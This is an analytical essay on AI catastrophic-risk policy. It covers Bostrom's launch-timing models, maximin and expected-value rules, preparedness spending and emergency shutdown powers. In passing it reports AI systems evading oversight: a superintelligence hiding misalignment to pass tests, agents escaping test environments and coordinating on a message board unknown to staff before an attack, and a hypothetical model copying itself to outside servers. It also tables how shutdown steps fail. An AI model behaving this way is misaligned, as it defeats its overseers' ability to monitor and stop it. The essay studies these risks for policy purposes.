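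Most of the pauses in this model last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because those are the points where Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows. The case for a short, late pause therefore depends almost entirely on the rates of progress he assumed. Those rates are broadly plausible, but nobody has measured them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines the same question with fewer fixed numbers. In its model, safety knowledge gained early protects more of the remaining development, but loses value as AI systems change. Knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date, and stronger models may make the research more productive. To justify a late pause, these advantages must outweigh the danger people have already run by then and the greater danger of pausing while a more capable system exists. They could easily fall short if the systems that come just before superintelligence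 are themselves dangerous.

Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once the system is available, through AI-designed weapons or a war over the technology. If the death rate doubled at that point, the best pause with an 80% starting risk would fall from 3 years to 1.3 years. If a medical breakthrough instead cut the death rate to the level he expects after a launch, the best pause with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to about 6 years.

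The first half of his maxim, "swift to harbor", comes from letting people choose both how fast they reach the system and how long they pause before launching it. With a 20% starting risk, the best plan would be to skip the five years of slower safety work, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This would launch the system four years earlier but raise the risk at launch from about 8.2% to 10.5%. For 8.2 billion people, the extra risk amounts to about 180 million expected deaths, compared with some 250 million deaths from ordinary causes over those four years. The case for hurrying is therefore fairly narrow even when only living people count, and a modest concern for future generations would reverse it. It also assumes that hurrying would not make the safety work worse.

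### Tests in place of a date

In Bostrom's last model, unlike those above, people don't know how dangerous the system is. When it becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing the test, so researchers learn little from one result, but several results can let them tell terrible systems from passable ones.

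Before the first test, the average of the seven possible risks is 40%, down from 50% when the system arrived. That estimate drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. The best plan is therefore to keep working and testing until the estimated risk is low enough to launch, given how fast it is still falling, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing. Expected welfare rises in both cases, but by less than 3%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumes. He adds that tests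 are useful only if the people in charge would act on a bad result.

The model assumes that a more dangerous system fails tests more often. *Full speed ahead!*, an essay by the mathematician Olle Häggström against recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its intelligence. If the worst systems could recognise a test and behave well during it, their passes would bring forward the launches that most need delaying. A launch policy that relies on tests therefore needs ones that a clever system cannot easily fool, such as direct examination of its internal workings.

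### Future generations and people's own wishes

Häggström objects most strongly to the paper's exclusion of future generations, especially because its author's earlier work made them central. In the forum discussion, one critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

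Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his overall position, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts separately. He also argued that the person-affecting view fits governments' behaviour better than equal concern for all possible future people does. The critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe. Both can be right, since people may care about the future of humanity, but much less than about their own families.

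Another commenter tested how much a little concern for later generations would matter. In the simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people maximize their own life expectancy by waiting eight months, and gain an average of 1,120 more years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The risk at launch would then be about 6%. So even mild concern for the future removes most of the case for an early launch.

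Häggström also thinks that Bostrom's models misrepresent what living people want. He suggests that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people who are dying might answer differently. Bostrom has no direct evidence on such a gamble either. He takes his figure for risk aversion from health studies, and few patients in those studies are likely to have been thinking about lives of 1,400 years or the death of everyone they know.

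Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before a launch. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but in the forum he gave a fair defence of the calculations, which is that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

### Long lives and failed launches

Several commenters thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, and said he chose it to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. With a 3% discount rate, replacing it with a billion years would hardly change his results. But if a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be about 19 years instead of nine.

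Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the benefits at launch, although treatments might reach only rich people or take decades to prove. Another critic complained that he never estimates how likely people are to achieve long lives without superintelligence, perhaps with help from specialised AI. Bostrom accepts that such progress would be a good reason to wait longer. He suggests that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, a launch in 50 years might make sense, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years.

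Bostrom's formulas multiply the benefit of launching by the chance of success, so they already account for Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that a failed launch would kill the sick too. If the risk were 99% and safety work could not reduce it, never launching would also be the best choice in his basic model. But the objection is a reason not to count 170,000 deaths against every day of delay. At a 50% risk, launching today would save at most half of the 63 million people who would otherwise die in the coming year. If a year of safety work cut the risk from 50% to 45%, waiting would save 410 million expected lives.

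### A licence for haste

Häggström fears that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is setting future generations aside for now a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom recommend haste and then disown the recommendation. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum, when another critic predicted that people would quote the paper misleadingly, Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no talent for staying on message.

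The criticism of the presentation is largely fair. The paper calls risky surgery the "appropriate analogy" without qualification, and a reader who remembers only that and the 97% would think the models support speed much more strongly than they do. Häggström's own summary is also a little misleading. He reports that immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk, but this is true only if safety work achieves nothing and nobody discounts the future. With a 50% risk and moderate safety progress, every version of the basic timing model favours waiting for years.

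Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can simply choose the launch date. He prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a developer that believes its own system is safer than a rival's becomes more willing to launch early as the perceived harm from a catastrophe grows. The developers most afraid of a careless rival may therefore have the strongest reason to launch early.

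## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are unknown

A government can use Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's waiting rule only if it has a probability of catastrophe to put into them, and informed estimates run from well under 1% to near certainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when people know the outcomes but have only vague probabilities or none. Superintelligence is at best a case of uncertainty. There are several rules for choosing under uncertainty, and they can lead to opposite policies on the same facts.

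### Four rules and an invented example

Suppose that advanced AI will prove either dangerous or benign, and that a government can let its development run at full speed, slow it while preparing for trouble, or halt it. The table gives invented payoffs for each choice, with halting set at zero in both cases.

| Policy | AI is dangerous | AI is benign | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
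| Full speed | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Pacing with preparation | −30 | 85 | −30 | 30 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the halt. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. But only the worst outcomes affect the choice, so it would still be the halt even if benign AI were worth a million or the chance of danger were one in a billion.

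Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded in the same case. Pacing falls 30 short of a halt if AI is dangerous and 15 short of full speed if AI is benign. Each of the other policies could fall 100 short, so the rule selects pacing. It gives weight to lost benefits, which maximin does not, but people have to say how much better one outcome is than another.

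The expected-value rule needs a probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, full speed is worth 100 − 200p, pacing is worth 85 − 115p, and a halt is worth 0. Full speed is best when p is below about 18%, pacing between 18% and about 74%, and a halt above that. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and someone who puts it at 70% would therefore both choose pacing. But someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 5% would still choose full speed.

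These results assume that preparation works. If it works so badly that pacing yields −95 when AI is dangerous, the expected value of pacing drops to 85 − 180p. Full speed is then best up to 50% and a halt beyond that, so pacing is never the best choice. At 50%, full speed and a halt are both worth zero. Pacing gives up 15 relative to full speed if AI is benign, so it has to save more than 15 if AI is dangerous, which means a payoff better than −85. Whether a middle course is prudent therefore depends on what people achieve with the extra time, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown.

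Minimax regret does not account for this. With the payoff at −95, pacing has a largest regret of 95 and the other policies have 100, so the rule still picks pacing, although it is now almost as disastrous as full speed. A government that likes compromises should be wary of this rule because it selects them so easily.

Keeping options open means taking steps that can be undone while information is still arriving, and putting off steps that cannot. Suppose the government can wait for a test that reveals whether AI is dangerous, but waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 5. It would then halt if AI is dangerous and go full speed if it is safe, for an expected value of 95 − 100p, where p is the probability of danger. Waiting beats pacing at every probability. It beats full speed when p is above 5%, and a halt when p is below 95%. If the test missed half of all dangerous systems, waiting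 would beat full speed only when p is above 10%. A test that revealed nothing would leave the government 5 worse off.

### Precaution, with dangers on both sides

Maximin is close to what many people mean by the precautionary principle, but official versions of the principle vary in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could meet that standard by funding safety research. The 1998 Wingspread version, written by scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, it would require developers to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, much as the Future of Life Institute demands.

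The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under four conditions, which he develops from the work of John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, they are:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The policies that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

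Superintelligence probably meets the first condition, and extinction clearly meets the third. The fourth is a real constraint, since Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle, reports general agreement that a far-fetched threat does not justify precaution. Thorstad's objections to the argument from power-seeking bear on whether the threat is far-fetched, but so do the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Those incidents make some loss of control realistic, though not extinction in particular.

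The second condition is the hardest to meet. In Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited wealth could raise an average American's utility by only a sixth, so someone comfortable might well care little about getting richer. But a patient whom a cure would save would care a great deal about getting it. Gardiner's principle therefore gives a comfortable young person much more reason to reject superintelligence than it gives someone who is dying.

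The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally in *The Paralyzing Principle* that risks are "on all sides of social situations", so a regulator who took precautions against all of them would have to forbid every step, including doing nothing. The invented example omits this problem by scoring a halt at zero in both cases. If a halt might leave people exposed to a pandemic that AI would have stopped, and that outcome scored −50, the maximin choice would be pacing instead.

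This objection is strong against universal precaution but weaker against Gardiner's version, which singles out unacceptable outcomes. Deaths during a delay are terrible, but they leave survivors who can change the policy, and extinction does not.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) argues that the maximin rule is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in some circumstances. In one of them, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI meets the conditions for using the rule.

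Chisholm and Clarke, whom the encyclopedia cites as supporters of minimax regret, recommend "dual purpose" policies, which avoid most of the argument because they bring benefits even if the threat never appears. For example, a system that detects outbreaks early would be useful against natural diseases as well as AI-designed ones. Another proposal asks regulators to give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. Critics object that this would distort people's beliefs over time. Defenders of the proposal would limit it to regulators, whose job is to prevent harm, and leave scientists to weigh evidence evenly.

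### Catastrophic tails

Expected value is also hard to use when nobody can rule out extremely bad outcomes. Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that scarce data leave people with a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which probability shrinks slowly as outcomes get worse. The expected loss can then be infinite.

Jones's utility function with γ = 2 contains the term −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each outcome is a tenth as likely as the one before and about ten times as bad, so each adds roughly the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit as more outcomes are included. A society that acted on this calculation would give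 up almost everything it has to rule out these extreme outcomes.

Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally. He accepted that the loss needs a limit, and concluded that the answer then depends heavily on that limit and on the shape of the tail, for which there is hardly any evidence. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the infinite result requires both a fat tail and a utility that falls without limit as consumption nears zero. Robert Pindyck argued that once the loss is limited, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one.

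The critics are right to reject the infinite penalty, at least for AI. In Jones's models, extinction is a finite loss because its utility is zero, yet survival on almost no consumption is infinitely worse than death. This ranking is an oddity of the formula and should not guide policy. An infinite penalty would also apply to any unlimited catastrophe that AI might prevent, so it could not help a government decide whether to build AI or stop. Weitzman's more modest point still holds, because a single average estimate of harm can leave out most of what matters. A government could reasonably spend more to make the worst outcomes less likely than it would spend on the same cut in average damage.

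### Learning by waiting and learning by use

If people will know more later, they may not need to settle on a probability now. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come, and more sectors should switch, starting with those where the harm would be smallest.

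In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. Bayes' rule lowers the 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

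If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows full adoption because the damage grows with the technology, which makes being stuck with it worse. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In their formula, damage that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 units at 2.6% growth and 500 units at 3.8%, because the second rate is so close to the 4% discount rate. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the chosen growth and discount rates. By the same formula, the safest sectors should start sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of about 18.

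Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but a single tax for all sectors may leave the most harmful ones adopting first. They suggest letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely while dangerous ones wait. Their model supports caution about where people use AI more than about building superintelligence, since a dangerous system could escape from a company before the company sells it.

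The case for waiting also assumes that people learn about harms over time, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and examines what happens if harms appear only in use. Laboratory tests can't easily show how chatbots affect education or how misinformation spreads, because people change their behaviour in response.

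In his model, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and may also do damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of harm is μ, and the more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the likelier they are to discover any harm. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile when μ is below b/d. If people can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, the condition becomes

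μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (His manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from his payoffs.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 25% to 39%. Even a planner who expects AI to do net harm should then adopt it fully, to find out.

If adoption is permanent, learning from use is worth much less. With the same numbers, the threshold is about 29%, and people should adopt only partway at first. Irreversibility makes optimists more careful. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt everything at once if there were nothing to learn, but should now start at about 69%. The chance to learn also makes some pessimists more willing to adopt.

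Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument for speed is persuasive for current models whose use people can scale back. It does not apply to a system that might kill everyone, because people would discover the harm too late to act. They have to learn about superintelligence from weaker systems, confined systems or theory. Gans also finds that preparation partly replaces learning by use, because people gain less from rushing to discover how harmful AI is if they can limit the damage and can still withdraw it.

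### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and over time. The company decides how far to scale up in each period, and it cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or escapes some of the harm if it is bad.

In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that level the legal maximum and updates it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however reckless its preferences are within the model.

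If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes as fast as the law allows, society gets exactly what the regulator would have achieved alone. The company goes slower only if it has learned, or may soon learn, something bad. Because the company is keener on the technology than society is, anything that makes it hesitate should worry society even more, so its caution does no harm. This holds along every path, though the proof is long.

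Other rules can match this guarantee, for instance by adding payments below the maximum. But the regulator would later see a way to improve on those rules, so companies would have reason to doubt that they would last. Of the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator such a reason to abandon it. The result still holds in an extension where waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation (2024)*, reached a similar result for caps that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

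The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but the regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is bad. A regulator that starts at 1% would usually set a much looser limit than one that starts at 50%, and the theorem does not show which starting probability is right. The model also has only one company and a limit that nobody can break. It is a good argument for writing rules that change with the evidence, but a much weaker argument for any particular speed.

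### Paying to keep choices open

In 2026, RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, applied the idea of keeping options open to national strategy. *Import AI 473*, a September newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, summarises the resulting "Freedom of Action" strategy, which recommends that the United States spend money now to preserve its choices because nobody knows which policy will turn out best.

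RAND compares seven broad strategies. The United States could try to dominate AI, develop it jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or rely on voluntary coordination and preparedness. It could seek a verified global moratorium, or halt its own most advanced work and use threats or force to stop other countries. If everything else failed, it could build isolated settlements in which some people might survive. Or it could accelerate and trust markets to make AI safe. The choice depends on five questions:

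| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building it becomes more attractive | Restrain it or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperative limits are possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
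| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Others can press on regardless |

The spending falls into four areas. The first two are an "ecosystem" in which people keep control of their lives alongside AI, and a security system that can monitor AI development and verify agreements. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) had described these as the two prerequisites for enjoying AI's benefits. The strategy's other two areas are reform of the national security agencies and help, including emergency plans, for citizens, companies and officials to respond.

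Most of these purchases would be useful under several of the seven strategies, which is the best argument for them. A tool that verifies how countries use their AI chips would help with both a moratorium and joint development. A country can also widen its choices without slowing AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, recommends measures to avoid disaster and preserve long-term options without restricting the pace of progress. Clark thinks current US policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

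But pursuing some options makes others harder. A country that visibly prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes will find it harder to persuade China to build superintelligence jointly. The strategy's two aims, US advantage and human survival, could also conflict if survival required giving up a lead. Restrictions can close options too, because regulators may find a mistaken pause hard to undo. Clark gives nuclear power as an example. Other options disappear if nobody acts. Once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy.

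## What preparation costs and what a contingency plan contains

Keeping choices open costs money. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much a country should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, assuming somebody will build advanced AI anyway. He starts with COVID, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

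The 4% of GDP given up during the pandemic was cheap by the usual measure, which values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is then worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of the $85,000 GDP per person is about $3,400. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 were also partly protecting themselves, whereas nobody can buy personal protection from superintelligence, so governments and AI companies would have to do the spending.

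### How well the money has to work

Jones's figure of $100,000 a person is for avoiding the whole of a 1% risk, which no budget is likely to achieve. He therefore models the risk that remains after spending x as

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

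Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions and a risk of at most 2%. About 65% of them justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average was 8.1%. In a third of them, where the risk was low and spending achieved little, the best amount was zero.

These figures are too high. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 a person. The formula measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but it counts only one year of spending when people would pay for ten.

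If the period is ten years, correcting this makes the risk needed for each result ten times as large. The best amount to spend would be 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk, which is the AI researchers' median. At a 1% risk, the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount would be zero. By a rough recalculation, it would also be zero in most of the simulations, but above zero in about half of them if the risk could be as high as 10%.

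Spending 1% of GDP a year on preparation for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. To do that, the programme would have to remove about a sixtieth of a 5% risk, about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or about 85% of a 0.1% risk.

There is little evidence about how much safety a dollar buys, though this matters as much as the size of the danger. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US experts to assess 11 categories of measures. The experts were not very optimistic that the measures were feasible.

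Public spending on AI safety is so low that the exact target hardly matters yet. One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, while the National Science Foundation's grants for AI safety research in 2023 came to $20 million. Companies also spend on safety but rarely publish totals. Even if $280 billion a year would be too much, some projects are probably far more effective than Jones's main case assumes, and a government could fund those first.

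### A case that ignores future generations

Jones's main results count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain why a government might prefer to argue this way. A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of all future generations would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would not tolerate this for long. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

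They apply it to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade:

1. They assume that the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
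3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit would exceed the package's cost even without counting later generations.

The arithmetic is sound, but the first step is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Most of the money would be spent on pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. On their figures, the AI part would be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe in one world out of 65,000. That threshold is very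 low, and it is a better argument for modest spending on AI safety than Jones's model provides.

The argument for spending does not automatically justify delay. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens on living people, who might miss out on cures and longer lives.

### What cannot be left until later

Some problems will arise before an aligned superintelligence exists to solve them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some opportunities to deal with later problems will have passed by then. A government that saved money by waiting for such a system to solve the remaining problems would therefore act too late on some of them.

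This argument helps separate preparations that can wait for better AI from those that can't. Better AI may well design a vaccine faster than today's scientists can, so the design work can partly wait, but building a factory to make the vaccine can't. Legal powers, agreed triggers and trained staff can't wait either, because legislatures and agencies take months or years to create them, and the emergency may be the failure of the AI system that was supposed to help.

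### Detection and the trigger

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) base their proposals for AI emergencies on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or what form they will take. One of their three scenarios is loss of control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

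Suppose an American developer's unreleased model has copied itself to outside servers and is breaking into other companies. A response can't begin until somebody notices. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together for months through a message board that the staff did not know about. OpenAI had been monitoring only what it considered its riskiest work. Governments would probably notice even later, because they rely mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring.

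Next, someone has to decide that the signs amount to an emergency. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of trouble, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because it began in a test and ended in another company's systems.

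The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has more specific triggers:

- AI sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended behaviour by the AI kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- AI hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring.
- AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second trigger is clear, but it would come late in a fast-moving disaster. The last two could come early, but they are so broad that ordinary cheating on a task might qualify. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu (2026), who introduced the bill, cites the Hugging Face attack in support of it in *AI is already too powerful*, but that attack started in a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have covered it.

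Developers can also set triggers for themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has promoted "if-then commitments," in which a developer commits to delaying its work if a model reaches a stated level of capability and stated safeguards are not in place. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because it restricts hardly anything until the capability appears.

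OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. According to Forlini, the company had promised to pause a model's development if its cybersecurity abilities became "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required stricter security for all work on Astra and kept much of that work on hold until it met the new standard, but let some training continue. The company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

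The commitment clearly affected what OpenAI did. But the company chose the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it, and decided which work was safe enough to continue. An outside evaluator with access to the tests would make such a trigger much more credible.

### Who could stop a runaway model

OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule gives people a default for when they are unsure and would otherwise wait.

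In the example, a pause inside the company would come too late because copies are already running elsewhere. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps that people could take, from most precise to bluntest.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
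| Cut network access and cancel passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | There are many connections, and the legal powers are untested |
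| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI runs abroad |

The first four steps depend on private companies, and the government hardly needs special powers if they cooperate. If they refuse, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Cutting it might not work anyway, because in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. They argue that most proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

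The US government came closest to using an emergency power in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The government worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline.

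The order worked quickly, but it restricted who could use a model, so a similar order would be a poor way to stop a model acting on its own. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law lets the government control access to AI at all. Lieu complains that officials had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown.

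His bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. After determining that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, from suspending some users to shutting down the model. The bill has not become law, and it would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. It would not help much in the example if the copies were on servers that the developer didn't control.

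Britain has a clearer system for coordinating a response, but its powers over AI are also uncertain. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the technology department's register of AI risks includes loss of control. In an acute crisis, ministers and officials would meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR) to coordinate the central government's response under *The Amber Book*, the government's crisis guide.

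A meeting of COBR does not by itself give anyone the power to shut down a data centre. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The Act could plausibly cover an AI that was disrupting banks or the electricity supply, but it would be harder to invoke before any damage was visible. If the developer were American, the British government would still depend on the US government or the company.

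The MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let the Secretary of State order data centres, or AI systems in them, to shut down in an emergency. Computer Weekly reports that it would also require operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. That would partly fill the gap that Colgan and colleagues identify in American proposals.

### Recovery and exercises

Researchers have written a lot about preventing loss of control but very little about how to respond to it, according to Gruetzemacher (2026). Stopping the model is only part of the response. Investigators also need evidence, companies have to find every account the model used, and hospitals or banks that relied on it need a substitute.

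Lieu's bill would require a developer under an order to preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check. The bill also asks regulators to consider requiring a way to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Under the British plan, data centres would have to reduce the risk and add monitoring before resuming work after an incident.

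After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way for its models to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. It gave priority to safety research. A contingency plan could follow the same order, since a complete halt would also stop the people trying to find out what went wrong.

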